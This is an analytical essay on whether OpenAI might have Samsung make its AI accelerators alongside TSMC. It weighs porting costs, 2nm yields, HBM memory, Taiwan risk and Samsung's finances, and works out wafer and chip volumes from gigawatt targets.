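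Bargaining power alone would be a poor reason for a port, even with a million chips. A 10 percent discount on $1,150 of silicon per chip would save $115 million, less than half the assumed cost of the port. To justify the port, the customer would also have to value the extra supply or the protection against trouble at its main foundry.

Because the cost is fixed, making the same chip at two foundries favors companies with long production runs. The split by generation is different because the customer has to design the new chip anyway. *Chiplet Actuary* has a useful way to see this. It divides the one-time cost of a single chip, leaving out the package, into three parts:

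one-time cost = K<sub>m</sub>S<sub>m</sub> + K<sub>c</sub>S<sub>c</sub> + C

K<sub>m</sub>S<sub>m</sub> is the cost of designing and checking the functional blocks, which grows with their area S<sub>m</sub>. K<sub>c</sub>S<sub>c</sub> is the cost of laying out and verifying the whole chip, which grows with its area S<sub>c</sub>. C covers fixed costs such as licenses and masks. A company that makes an existing chip at a second foundry pays roughly the last two costs again without getting a new product. A new generation of chip incurs all three costs once, whether TSMC or Samsung makes it.

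The remaining cost is getting used to Samsung. If the new design kit, fresh licenses and extra test chips came to $50 million, again an assumption, they would add $1,000 to each chip in a run of 50,000 and $50 to each in a run of a million. Even for the small run, that is a fifth of the added cost in the $250 million example, and a better price or an earlier production slot at Samsung could make up for it. This is why a startup like FuriosaAI could use Samsung for one generation and TSMC for the next, while the companies that made the same advanced processor at both were Apple and Tesla.

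## Why OpenAI might add Samsung, and what Samsung could supply

OpenAI has not said that it wants Samsung to make its processors, so any account of its motives is guesswork. Four motives are plausible: TSMC is short of capacity, a competing offer could lower the price, Taiwan is a risky place to depend on, and Samsung sells the scarce memory that accelerators need. A chip that engineers began laying out for Samsung in late 2026 would be unlikely to reach a data center before about 2028, so all four depend on what Samsung could deliver by then. Samsung's record in 2026 is useful mainly as a guide to that.

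### TSMC's shortage

Semicon Leaders Asia's *TSMC Flags Severe Capacity Gap as AI Workloads Outpace Advanced-Node Supply* (2025) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company's capacity at advanced nodes, including 3nm, was "about three times short." In the article's interpretation, customers wanted three times as many wafers as TSMC could make. Buyers tend to ask for more than they need in a shortage, so the real gap was probably smaller.

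TSMC evidently believed much of the demand was real. According to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*, Wei expected shortages to continue into 2027 and beyond, and TSMC was expanding capacity at 3nm, the node Jalapeño uses. It had not previously added capacity to a node after output had peaked. Capacity at the next node, 2nm, was also tight. Lee (2026) reported on December 2, 2026, in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*, that Amazon and Google were considering Samsung as a manufacturer.

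TSMC does not publish how it allocates capacity among customers. Wei said that it does not "play favorites," but customers that committed early are presumably ahead of new ones in the queue. Nvidia is OpenAI's most important competitor for that capacity, since its Rubin processors use the same 3nm node as Jalapeño. TrendForce, citing Tom's Hardware, expected OpenAI to compete with Nvidia for wafers, HBM and advanced packaging for the foreseeable future, but did not quantify the packaging shortage. OpenAI may be better placed than most newcomers because Broadcom, a long-standing TSMC customer, has reportedly helped it secure capacity.

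OpenAI has a strong reason to want more chips than TSMC will allot it. Its executives have repeatedly signaled that access to computing power is the only thing limiting revenue growth, according to an article in The Information on OpenAI's $10 billion order from the chip company Cerebras. OpenAI also has deals with Nvidia, AMD and Amazon. These deals give it a choice of designs but do little to relieve a shortage at TSMC, because TSMC makes the main AI chips of all four companies. Having Samsung manufacture some of OpenAI's chips would relieve such a shortage.

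### Samsung's own capacity

Samsung's foundry was also running out of capacity, according to Hsiao (2026) in *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry*, published in the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes on the day Kim spoke. Hsiao thought Kim's remark mattered more as a sign of where Samsung's advanced wafers were going than as news of another customer. A month earlier, Wang (2026) had reported in *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* that the foundry could approach full utilization in the second half of the year, after a long period with too little work.

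Utilization is the share of a foundry's capacity in use. It covers many nodes, so a foundry can be nearly full overall and still have room on one of them. Samsung attributed its foundry's growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to base dies for HBM (Baburajan, 2026, *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion*). Those dies go into Samsung's own memory stacks. If Samsung makes them on the same equipment as customers' processors, a large processor order from OpenAI could compete for capacity with the memory OpenAI also wants from Samsung.

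Most of Samsung's new capacity will come from its plant in Taylor, Texas. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* puts the plant's target at about 50,000 wafer starts a month. Tesla is first in line for that capacity, and other customers are lining up. Sukchae Kang, a Samsung foundry executive, said on a July earnings call that the business expected to win more than twice as many 2nm projects in 2026 as in 2025 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung foundry to double 2nm design wins in 2026 on Broadcom talks*).

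By 2028, Samsung should have more 2nm capacity and more customers for it. Even with long waits at both Samsung and TSMC, a second supplier would still be useful to OpenAI, which can use every accelerator it gets. But OpenAI would have to reserve wafers well in advance, as it does at TSMC, because it could not count on Samsung having spare capacity at short notice.

### Taiwan, Korea and Texas

TSMC's most advanced plants are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A war or a blockade could stop shipments for months or longer, and no other company could quickly replace the lost chips. TechSpot, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that some companies that used to work only with TSMC are now talking to Samsung as a hedge against global uncertainty.

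Samsung's Korean foundry lines are at Pyeongtaek, Hwaseong and Giheung. Production there would not depend on Taiwan, but South Korea faces a threat from North Korea, and a war over Taiwan could also disrupt shipping around Korea. Location is therefore mainly a reason to use Samsung's plants in Texas. OpenAI already bears some of the Korean risk if Samsung supplies Jalapeño's memory.

The Taylor plant has been delayed repeatedly. TechPowerUp reported that Samsung temporarily withdrew workers from the site in September 2024 because of poor 2nm yields, and that mass production moved from late 2024 to 2026. Construction stalled through 2024 and into 2025. *Samsung Foundry reportedly finalizes xAI deal for Taylor AI chips* (Gülen, 2025) cites an analyst at NH Investment & Securities who said the plant had virtually no customers as late as July 2025. Tesla signed its contract that month.

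Construction then sped up. TrendForce relayed a Korean report that the plant was 93.6 percent complete by the end of September 2025, with the rest due by July 2026. In December 2025 Gülen gave early 2026 as the start of operations, but Samsung did not hold a ceremony for moving in the equipment until April. By August, according to Tom's Hardware, Samsung planned to start trial production by the end of the year and mass production in 2027. Reports in September that Taylor was ahead of schedule referred to this timetable. Mass production is more than two years behind the original schedule.

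Tom's Hardware also reports that a delayed engineering run on Samsung's 2nm line has set Tesla's AI6 back by about six months, pushing volume production toward late 2027. This is more worrying for OpenAI than the construction delays because it concerns the process a new customer would use. In *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, a Digitimes commentary from October, Liang (2026) argued that stable output and competitive yields at Taylor will determine whether Samsung can turn its orders into a broader recovery.

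TSMC also has an American plant. Its first factory in Arizona began making 4nm chips in late 2024, and Tesla is counting on TSMC to make its AI6.5 processor there. OpenAI could therefore reduce its dependence on Taiwan without changing foundries, if TSMC would sell it enough Arizona wafers. Adding Samsung would give OpenAI a second supplier as well as a second location, so a technical failure at one company or a shift in TSMC's priorities would not affect both suppliers.

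A die made in Texas also has to be joined to its memory. Samsung's full plan for Taylor includes an advanced packaging facility, but Samsung narrowed the project, and the US government cut its maximum subsidy from $6.4 billion to $4.745 billion. If OpenAI had to send dies from Taylor to Korea for packaging, it would avoid Taiwan but still depend on shipments across the Pacific. Location is a sound reason to add Samsung, but OpenAI will not benefit from it until Taylor has made chips in volume for about a year.

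### Memory as an inducement

Samsung can supply HBM, which TSMC cannot. TrendForce reported in August that memory makers had already committed their capacity through 2027, and the shortage had reportedly led Nvidia to test versions of its Rubin Ultra processor with less memory. Samsung forecast that demand for AI memory would exceed the industry's supply by more in 2027 than in 2026, according to Baburajan's account of its October results.

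A promised supply of memory could therefore be worth more to OpenAI than a discount on wafers, and Samsung could favor memory customers that also buy processor dies and packaging. Its recent agreements show that it offers these products together. In March 2026, Samsung and AMD (2026) signed a memorandum of understanding on AI memory and computing, and the head of Samsung's chip division also mentioned its foundry and packaging in the announcement.

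A much larger agreement followed on July 25 with Broadcom, which laid out Jalapeño. Samsung said the cooperation would cover memory, contract manufacturing and packaging and would exceed $200 billion through 2030, according to Yang in *Samsung Elec wins $200 billion Broadcom AI chip partnership, boosting foundry push*. The agreement is another memorandum of understanding, and its total includes memory, so Fortune (2026) overstated it by calling it a contract "to make chips for Broadcom."

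Evertiq's *Samsung, Broadcom expand collaboration across memory, foundry tech* (2026) reports that the memory part of the collaboration concerns HBM for Broadcom's next AI accelerators. The foundry part covers Broadcom products on Samsung's 2nm and later nodes, "including" wireless communications chips, the only products named. That wording could include accelerators, but the announcement doesn't commit Broadcom to having Samsung make one. Five days later Kang still said Samsung was in talks with Broadcom on multiple projects, and in October Liang still called Broadcom's 2nm orders "potential."

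Neither memorandum shows that Samsung makes memory conditional on foundry orders. OpenAI's case is evidence that it does not, because Samsung signed a letter of intent to supply memory while TSMC was to make OpenAI's processor. Samsung could still give foundry customers priority when it allocates scarce HBM, without putting this in a contract, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

The Broadcom memorandum could also help OpenAI if it leads Broadcom to adapt its fast connections to Samsung's 2nm process for its own products. That would reduce one obstacle to a Samsung version of an OpenAI chip, and OpenAI would not have to pay for all the work. However, the wireless chips need different circuits from an accelerator, so the benefit depends on how far the cooperation goes.

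### What is known about 2nm yields

A Samsung contact confirmed to Wccftech that the company does not comment on its yields. All the published figures therefore come from analysts, unnamed sources or other publications, and they conflict.

TrendForce (2025), citing the Korean outlet The Bell, put the yield of Samsung's first 2nm process at about 50 percent in September 2025, up from around 30 percent early that year. Wccftech later cited an estimate of 20 percent for the second half of 2025, rising to the mid-50s in less than a year, and warned that the yield might drop to 40 percent. The two accounts of late 2025 are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different chips. Another Wccftech article reported that the investment firm KeyBank put the yield below 40 percent, while sources cited by TrendForce said it exceeded 60 percent at the upper end.

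In August 2026, Tom's Hardware put the figure near 55 percent, which it described as below the level Samsung needs to run advanced nodes at a profit. Fifty-five percent is a reasonable central estimate, but it is uncertain by at least ten points either way.

TSMC is ahead of Samsung at both 2nm and 3nm, according to SamMobile, and few people in the industry would dispute that. The size of its lead is much less certain. *OpenAI's Samsung Pivot* (Park, 2026) puts TSMC's yield above 80 percent and Samsung's 2nm yield between 50 and 60 percent, but gives no source for either figure. The byline calls Park a "Forkast mind," apparently an AI writer on the Forkast site. The 80 percent figure can be used as an assumption in an example, but not as a measurement.

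Samsung's yields have improved a great deal since 2024, when TechPowerUp reported that they were 10 to 20 percent for its gate-all-around transistors, compared with 60 to 70 percent at TSMC's comparable nodes. Foundries usually keep finding and removing causes of defects after a process enters production, so Samsung's yield could be much higher in 2028 than in 2026. TSMC's should rise too, but it has less room to improve.

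The published yields are also for a different kind of chip from OpenAI's. The Bell's figure was for the Exynos 2600, a phone processor far smaller than Jalapeño's computing die. TrendForce noted that real yields vary with die size.

### How yield changes the cost of a die

The cost of the silicon in a working chip follows from three numbers:

cost per good die = wafer price / (dies per wafer × yield)

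This example assumes that both foundries charge $30,000 for a 2nm wafer, the consulting firm's estimate from the earlier cost calculation. Their real prices are confidential. A 300-millimeter wafer holds about 640 phone-sized dies of one square centimeter. Each good die costs $85 at a 55 percent yield and $59 at an 80 percent yield. Samsung could make up that difference by discounting the wafer 31 percent, which would be steep but conceivable.

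A die of 8.4 square centimeters, the size of Jalapeño's, is a different matter. In the simple model of randomly scattered defects, a die that is 8.4 times as large has to avoid defects in 8.4 times the area, so its yield is the small chip's yield raised to the power 8.4. A yield of 55 percent becomes 0.7 percent, or less than one good die per wafer. That result is too pessimistic, because real defects tend to come in clusters, which spoil some dies several times over and leave others clean. A common refinement allows for this:

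yield = (1 + DA/α)<sup>−α</sup>

D is again the number of defects per square centimeter, and A is the die's area. A smaller α means the defects are more clustered. The table assumes α = 2, uses a D calculated from the small chip's yield, and counts only dies with no defects.

| Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Cost per good 1 cm² chip | Good 8.4 cm² dies per wafer | Cost per good 8.4 cm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
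| 40% | $117 | 1.8 | $17,000 |
| 55% | $85 | 4.0 | $7,600 |
| 60% | $78 | 5.1 | $5,800 |
| 80% | $59 | 15.4 | $2,000 |

A foundry with a 55 percent yield on phone chips would use nearly four times as much silicon for each good large die as one with an 80 percent yield. To match its rival's cost per good die, it would have to sell the $30,000 wafer for about $7,700. The earlier example of 26 good dies per wafer corresponds to a yield of about 90 percent on phone chips, higher than most published estimates for a 2nm node.

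The table exaggerates Samsung's disadvantage for a chip like Jalapeño, because OpenAI can switch off faulty cores and use the rest of the die. At 55 percent, the model implies an average of six defects per large die, compared with two at 80 percent. A design with 64 core slices can probably tolerate two bad ones, but six defects would be harder to accept, and some would fall in parts of the chip that have no spare. Some phone chips also fail for reasons that have little to do with size, such as transistors that are too slow throughout the die. The model wrongly counts these failures as defects that multiply with area.

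OpenAI could avoid much of the problem by giving Samsung a smaller die to make. Two dies of 4.2 square centimeters each, joined in one package, would cost about $2,700 in total at the 55 percent yield, roughly a third as much as one large die. Packaging and testing would cost more with two dies, and data would have to pass between them. Still, a later accelerator that OpenAI designed this way from the start would suit Samsung much better than a copy of Jalapeño.

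Low yields also reduce the value of Samsung's capacity. If OpenAI reserved 5,000 wafers a month, a tenth of the goal for Taylor, it would get about 20,000 perfect large dies a month at 55 percent and about 77,000 at 80 percent.

### Price and bargaining power

Samsung could protect OpenAI from most of this by charging for each working die instead of each wafer, and so bearing the cost of failures itself. Foundries sometimes accept this arrangement to win a customer, but Samsung may not agree to it now that its factories are filling up. In September 2026, Samsung and Qualcomm had still not settled price, yield or process optimization for 2nm phone processors, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist*. Samsung would presumably have closed that deal faster if it were desperate for orders at any price.

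A customer can also threaten to move to a second foundry to get a lower price from the first, even if the second never makes any chips. This works well in a slump. In 2026, TSMC could have sold other customers any wafers that OpenAI gave up, so the threat would have had little force. OpenAI might get other benefits, such as an earlier production slot, but a large discount is unlikely while the shortage lasts.

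### Samsung's losses and its memory profits

Samsung's foundry has lost money since 2022. Industry sources cited by Wccftech put the loss at 1 trillion to 2 trillion won a quarter, or about $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion. Securities analysts expected the foundry and System LSI together to lose less in 2026, 2 trillion to 3 trillion won over the whole year, according to SBS Star's *Samsung's Han Jin-man Expects Foundry Turnaround by 2028, Vows to Recover Competitiveness*.

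Forecasts of when the losses will end vary widely. *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years* (Farooqui, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a profit might come as early as the third quarter. Kang said in July that a turnaround was possible in the near term. But Han Jin-man, who runs the foundry, told employees in June to expect one by 2028. SBS Star describes this as a conservative estimate that allows for the cost of a new bonus scheme. Samsung said in October that the foundry's profitability had improved, but did not disclose whether it had made a profit. It publishes no separate accounts for the foundry.

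Samsung can easily afford these losses, though they would be alarming in an independent foundry. Its chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, nearly all of it evidently from memory. The full-year foundry loss that analysts expected is less than 3 percent of that quarter's profit. Samsung is therefore very unlikely to run out of money and abandon a foundry customer.

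Another risk is that Samsung could put memory ahead of contract chipmaking, because its limited engineers and buildings earn far more making memory for now. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung is reviving construction of its P5 plant at Pyeongtaek because of demand for AI memory. OpenAI would want firm commitments on wafers before it relied on a contract business that contributes so little to Samsung's profits.

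### Customers lost and won

Samsung's reputation is another obstacle. Shaik (2025) reported in *OpenAI reportedly chooses TSMC, not Samsung, to make its AI chips* that chips Samsung had made for Nvidia, Qualcomm and its own Exynos line showed signs of overheating and high power use, and that Nvidia and Qualcomm moved to TSMC. Shaik also wrote that no major outside customer had yet used Samsung's newer 3nm and 4nm processes. High power use would be a particular problem in OpenAI's data centers.

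OpenAI has apparently passed over Samsung's foundry once already, as Shaik's title indicates. Samsung's chairman, Jay Y. Lee, met Altman in Korea in early February 2025, amid speculation that Samsung might make OpenAI's chip. Days later, Reuters reported that the design would go to TSMC. Samsung's yields were much lower then, so the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would choose for a chip in 2028. But a friendly meeting between the two companies' leaders need not lead to a foundry order.

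Samsung has since found new customers. Tesla has a large contract, and its sister company xAI has reportedly signed one for custom AI chips to be made at Taylor, although Gülen's account relies on unnamed sources. SamMobile reports that Samsung already makes the latest processors for Groq, an inference chip company that Nvidia backs. Two of these three customers are Elon Musk's companies, which makes the customer base look less broad.

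Most of the other well-known companies are at an earlier stage. TrendForce (2026) relayed reports that Google was evaluating Samsung for its Axion processors, expected around 2028, and considering it for key components of its tenth-generation TPU. Google's TPU team had earlier visited Taylor to ask how much Samsung could supply, according to a Korean report that TrendForce cited. TrendForce also mentioned talks with Nvidia about a chip for self-driving cars and with Chinese carmakers, including BYD. Big chip designers have good reasons to consider Samsung while TSMC is short of capacity, and evaluating it commits them to little.

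In its October results, Samsung said it had won 2nm business that included orders from "hyperscale customers" for high-performance computing. The term normally refers to the largest cloud companies, such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but it could be stretched to include OpenAI, which operates on a similar scale. Samsung did not name the customers, and with Google and Amazon both reportedly interested, there is no particular reason to think that OpenAI is one of them.

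### Anthropic's talks with Samsung

The closest parallel to OpenAI is its rival Anthropic. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* first reported Anthropic's talks with Samsung, and TrendForce's September summary still described them as at an early stage, before any detailed design.

Anthropic's interest suggests that an AI developer can take Samsung seriously despite its yields. But such talks may mean little, because a company at this stage can study the foundry's technology, ask for prices and withdraw without having paid for a layout.

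The choice is easier for Anthropic in one respect. This would probably be its first accelerator, so it has no existing layout to port and no software tuned to another foundry's chip. OpenAI has a working design at TSMC and a second generation close to tape-out, so it would give up more by moving, or pay more to use both foundries. But OpenAI has already built a chip team and taken a design through tape-out, which would make it a less risky customer for Samsung. The two companies would also compete for the same 2nm wafers.

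### Which motives hold up

OpenAI's strongest reason to add Samsung is capacity. TSMC's shortage is well documented, OpenAI says that computing power limits its growth, and its other chip suppliers mostly depend on TSMC too. Samsung's yields weaken the case for making a very large die there in 2026, but a small improvement could make a smaller die worthwhile. Even an expensive accelerator can pay for itself if OpenAI could not otherwise get one.

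Location is the next reason to add Samsung, provided that Samsung makes the chips at Taylor, Texas, and packages them outside Taiwan. This would give OpenAI some protection against disruption in Taiwan, and OpenAI would have to decide how much extra to pay for it. That protection will become less valuable as TSMC expands in Arizona.

Memory may be as important a motive as capacity, but the evidence for it is weaker. Although Samsung clearly likes to sell memory, manufacturing and packaging together, there is no sign that OpenAI would get less HBM if it left its processors with TSMC. A report that Samsung had offered OpenAI additional memory in return for a foundry order would make memory the leading motive.

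Price is the weakest reason for OpenAI to add Samsung. OpenAI would have to pay for a new layout or for learning Samsung's process, Samsung would lose more dies on each wafer than TSMC, and TSMC has enough other buyers that it has little need to cut its prices. Price could become a stronger reason if the AI boom slowed and both foundries had idle factories, but OpenAI would then have much less need for a second foundry.

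## Does a second foundry imply very large volume?

Tom's Hardware inferred from Kim's remark that OpenAI must need a massive number of chips. The article made the inference in half a sentence, but the argument behind it needs three premises:

1. Samsung will make accelerators for OpenAI.
2. TSMC will keep making them too.
3. A company accepts the cost of two foundries only when one cannot supply enough chips.

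If all three premises are true, OpenAI needs a very large volume. Tom's Hardware did not state the last premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Tom's Hardware claimed only that two foundries would *suggest* massive volume, so the argument doesn't have to be conclusive. It is still a poor argument if OpenAI could easily have chosen a second foundry for another reason.

### Testing the premises

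Nobody has confirmed that Samsung will make OpenAI's accelerators, and by the rough estimates given earlier, there is only about one chance in four that Kim was talking about that. Google, Amazon and Anthropic are all reportedly considering Samsung, so OpenAI is likely to be evaluating it too, whatever Kim meant. But that doesn't make an order likely, and a company can evaluate a foundry without having any particular volume in mind.

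The premise about TSMC is much safer. Broadcom has started shipping Jalapeño, which TSMC makes, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026), a report on Broadcom's September earnings call. Production will continue to grow through 2027. OpenAI could in theory move everything to Samsung with a later generation, and so use both foundries only briefly. But a company short of accelerators would have little reason to leave the foundry with the better yields.

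A second foundry doesn't necessarily imply very large volume, because OpenAI could have reasons other than a chip shortage to use two. It might add Samsung to get a better price, production in Texas or more memory, none of which requires exceptional volume. It might also place a small trial order to test Samsung's process. FuriosaAI, a startup that needs far fewer chips, used Samsung for one generation and TSMC for the next.

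Apple and Tesla are the best support for inferring very large volume from a second foundry. Each had the same advanced processor made at both foundries, and each wanted more chips than it expected to get from one. Porting a chip to a second foundry also has a large fixed cost, which is hard to justify for a short production run. So the inference is fairly good if OpenAI has both foundries make the same chip, but poor if Samsung makes a different generation, which is more likely.

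If TSMC "cannot supply enough," OpenAI's order might be too big for its factories, or TSMC might have promised most of its capacity to others. TrendForce relayed a report that supports the second explanation. Google, Nvidia and AMD had reserved so much of TSMC's capacity, according to the report, that OpenAI might struggle to make enough chips for a custom design to save much money. OpenAI would then be turning to Samsung because it came too late to get enough capacity at TSMC, which is nearly the opposite of what Tom's Hardware inferred. Comparing an estimate of the wafers OpenAI needs with TSMC's output helps show which explanation is closer to the truth.

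### From gigawatts to chips

Broadcom has been more specific about volume than OpenAI. According to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in June 2026 that Broadcom had a "contractual commitment" to install 1.3 gigawatts for OpenAI in 2027, out of the 10 gigawatts planned by 2029. In September, Tan repeated the 1.3-gigawatt figure and said he expected OpenAI to deploy more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor. CRN's report of the September call gives no date for the 5 gigawatts, but Tan's other forecasts on the call ran to 2028.

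Only the 1.3 gigawatts is under contract. The 5 gigawatts is a supplier's forecast to its investors, and the 10 gigawatts is a goal that depends on financing.

Ten gigawatts could run at most 14.3 million Jalapeño chips at their rated 700 watts each, and the real number would be lower because a data center also needs electricity for other equipment. Shan and colleagues give a figure of about 160 kilowatts for 128 chips and their host rack. That is about 1,250 watts per chip, so 10 gigawatts would be enough for about 8 million.

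Eight million chips is a reasonable middle estimate, but two uncertainties could change it. Neither company has said whether the 10 gigawatts includes cooling and power supply losses. If it does, and these add 12 percent (an assumption), each chip needs 1,400 watts and the total falls to about 7 million. Jalapeño also stayed at or below 550 watts in OpenAI's tests. If OpenAI planned its sites around that figure rather than the chip's rated power, each chip would need about 1,100 watts and the total would rise to 9 million.

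The 8 million figure also assumes that every chip is a Jalapeño, but OpenAI will fill much of the 10 gigawatts with later generations. Tan said in June that each new chip tends to use more power and cost more, so a gigawatt powers fewer of them. The true number may therefore be well below 8 million. The number of wafers should change less, since designers usually make an accelerator more powerful by putting more silicon in it. For example, a package with two large dies counts as one chip but uses as much of a wafer as two Jalapeños.

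### From chips to wafers

About 61 dies the size of Jalapeño's fit on a wafer, as calculated earlier. That figure assumes a die of 840 square millimeters, which Tom's Hardware estimated by comparing the die with the memory stacks beside it in a poor photograph. The true size can't be much larger, because 840 is already close to the printing limit.

Nobody outside the companies knows the yield. The earlier example gave 26 perfect dies per wafer, a yield of 43 percent, but the share of usable dies could be much higher because OpenAI can switch off faulty cores. The table shows two assumed yields, 43 percent (26 dies per wafer) and 70 percent (43 dies per wafer).

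| Power | Status | Accelerators | Wafers at 70% usable | Wafers at 43% usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 GW | OpenAI's next goal | 80,000 | 1,900 | 3,100 |
| 1.3 GW | Under contract for 2027 | 1.04 million | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 5 GW | Broadcom's forecast, with the successor | 4 million | 93,000 | 154,000 |
| 10 GW | Goal for the end of 2029 | 8 million | 186,000 | 308,000 |

The wafer counts leave out the small input/output die and any chips lost in packaging, so they are slightly too low.

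TSMC does not publish its capacity at each node, but press estimates are fairly close. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) puts its 3nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, forecast 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter. The newsletter Global Semi Research, a weaker source, gives higher figures of 200,000 for 2026 and 250,000 for 2027.

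OpenAI's plans are far too small to overwhelm TSMC. At 180,000 wafers a month, TSMC's 3nm lines could make the silicon for the whole 10-gigawatt program in one to two months. The chips under contract for 2027 would take four to seven days. Even if OpenAI installed 5 gigawatts in one year, it would need only 4 to 7 percent of that year's 3nm wafers, and TSMC will probably make some of those chips on a newer node.

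Broadcom's plans for Anthropic support this. CRN reports that Broadcom expects to deliver 5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs to Anthropic in 2027, almost four times OpenAI's contracted amount, and possibly 10 more in 2028. Tan also said that Broadcom had the supply to double its AI chip revenue to about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and double it again in 2028. If that supply covers OpenAI's 5 gigawatts, OpenAI's planned volume does not require a new foundry. But Broadcom may already have been counting on some wafers from Samsung, with which it had signed its memorandum in July.

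A small share of TSMC's output can still be hard to get. In March, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis (Chiam, Xie, Wang et al., 2026), described a shortage of 3nm wafers. According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, the analysts expected effective use of the 3nm lines to pass 100 percent in the second half of 2026. Use can exceed 100 percent because TSMC can send wafers to other plants for some of their layers. The analysts also projected that AI chips would take 86 percent of 3nm output in 2027, up from just under 60 percent in 2026. Until now AI companies could get more wafers as phone makers cut their orders, but by 2027 few of those wafers will be left.

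So if TSMC cannot supply OpenAI, it is probably because other customers reserved its capacity first. This favors TrendForce's explanation, that OpenAI is a latecomer, over Tom's Hardware's, that its order is very large. OpenAI could run short of wafers at 1.3 gigawatts as easily as at 10.

Samsung would also be a strange choice for a company that wanted very large numbers of Jalapeño-sized chips. If OpenAI got a tenth of the output planned for Taylor, it would receive 240,000 to 920,000 defect-free dies of that size a year at the two yields discussed earlier. That is enough for 0.3 to 1.2 gigawatts, which is a useful addition but well short of what Broadcom expects to ship. Hsiao has warned that Samsung's foundry is itself running out of capacity, so a much larger allocation is unlikely.

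### What the memory order implies

The report about Samsung's HBM4 allows a second estimate of volume that doesn't rely on Broadcom's statements. Each Jalapeño uses 216 gibibytes, so the reported maximum of 100 million gigabytes for the second half of 2026 would be enough for about 463,000 chips if the Korean newspaper counted in binary units, as memory makers normally do, or about 430,000 if it used decimal units.

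At 1,250 watts each, 463,000 chips would use 0.58 gigawatts. That is nearly six times OpenAI's next goal of 100 megawatts, but less than half of what it has under contract for 2027. The memory order and the contract both suggest a scale of hundreds of thousands of chips to about a million. Because one figure comes from unnamed industry sources in Korea and the other from Broadcom's chief executive, their agreement is better evidence than either figure alone. The order is a maximum, so the actual number of chips may be lower.

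The timing is still odd. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the supply of AI chip components, assumes in its *Methodology* that HBM goes into a package about eight weeks before the finished accelerator ships. Memory delivered by December 2026 would then be in accelerators by about March 2027, but Shan and colleagues expect most of Jalapeño's output in late 2027. OpenAI or Broadcom may be stockpiling memory while they can get it. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia does this, and treats most of Nvidia's stock of raw materials for data center chips as HBM because HBM is expensive and was scarce in 2025.

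For the full 10 gigawatts, 8 million Jalapeños would need about 1.7 billion gigabytes of HBM, 17 times the reported order.

### Which component would run short first

An accelerator needs a processor die, memory and packaging, and a shortage of any one stops production. The table compares the amount of each needed for OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts with the supply in 2025, the latest full year for which Epoch AI has estimates of all three.

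| Component | Needed for 1.3 GW | Supply in 2025 | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 3nm wafers | 24,000 to 40,000 | 1.28 million | 2 to 3% |
| CoWoS packaging wafers | 52,000 | About 600,000 | 9% |
| HBM | 225 million gigabytes, or $3.4 billion | $35 billion | 10% |

The last two rows rely on further assumptions. CoWoS packages have a silicon base layer, which TSMC also makes on 300-millimeter wafers. Jalapeño's computing die and six memory stacks cover at least 1,560 square millimeters of it. Including the input/output die, the blank silicon and the gaps, a reasonable guess for the total area is 2,000 square millimeters, and about 20 pieces of that size fit on a wafer. Epoch AI measures memory supply in dollars, so the table assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte. At $10 the share would be 6 percent, and at $20 it would be 13 percent.

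AI chips use a much smaller share of the world's advanced logic wafers than of its HBM and CoWoS packaging, because phones, computers and networking equipment use those wafers too. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS and HBM in 2025 but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies.

Supply has changed since then, most of all in packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, with HBM replacing it as TSMC expands CoWoS. The TechSoda newsletter's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, citing TrendForce, expects CoWoS capacity to reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. It also projects that the packaging shortfall will shrink from about 20 percent to 10 percent over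 the year. Epoch AI assumes a lower capacity of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, still an increase of about 40 percent in a year.

HBM supply has not eased in the same way. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027 and reports that customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. It also expects advanced wafers to become a more serious bottleneck as Nvidia's Rubin and other new chips move to 3nm. In 2027, HBM would probably run short first, followed by 3nm wafers and then packaging. The evidence for putting HBM first is strong, but packaging could easily run short before wafers.

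OpenAI might run out of data center power before it runs out of any component. Shan and colleagues write that the company is limited by power rather than by money or floor space. In September, according to CRN, Tan told analysts, "We can ship significantly more," but he was not sure that customers could deploy the chips in time, because of delays in building data centers and getting memory. In the same call, however, he said that demand exceeded Broadcom's forecast and that the company would try to improve supply. He also had an interest in making a cautious forecast sound like a choice. His remarks therefore don't prove that Broadcom has plenty of chips, but they do suggest that wafers are only one of several limits.

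More wafers from Samsung would not raise the number of working accelerators if memory or electricity ran out first, which further weakens the premise that OpenAI would go to a second foundry only for volume. If OpenAI wanted volume above all, Samsung's most valuable contribution would be its high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### How much a Samsung order would prove

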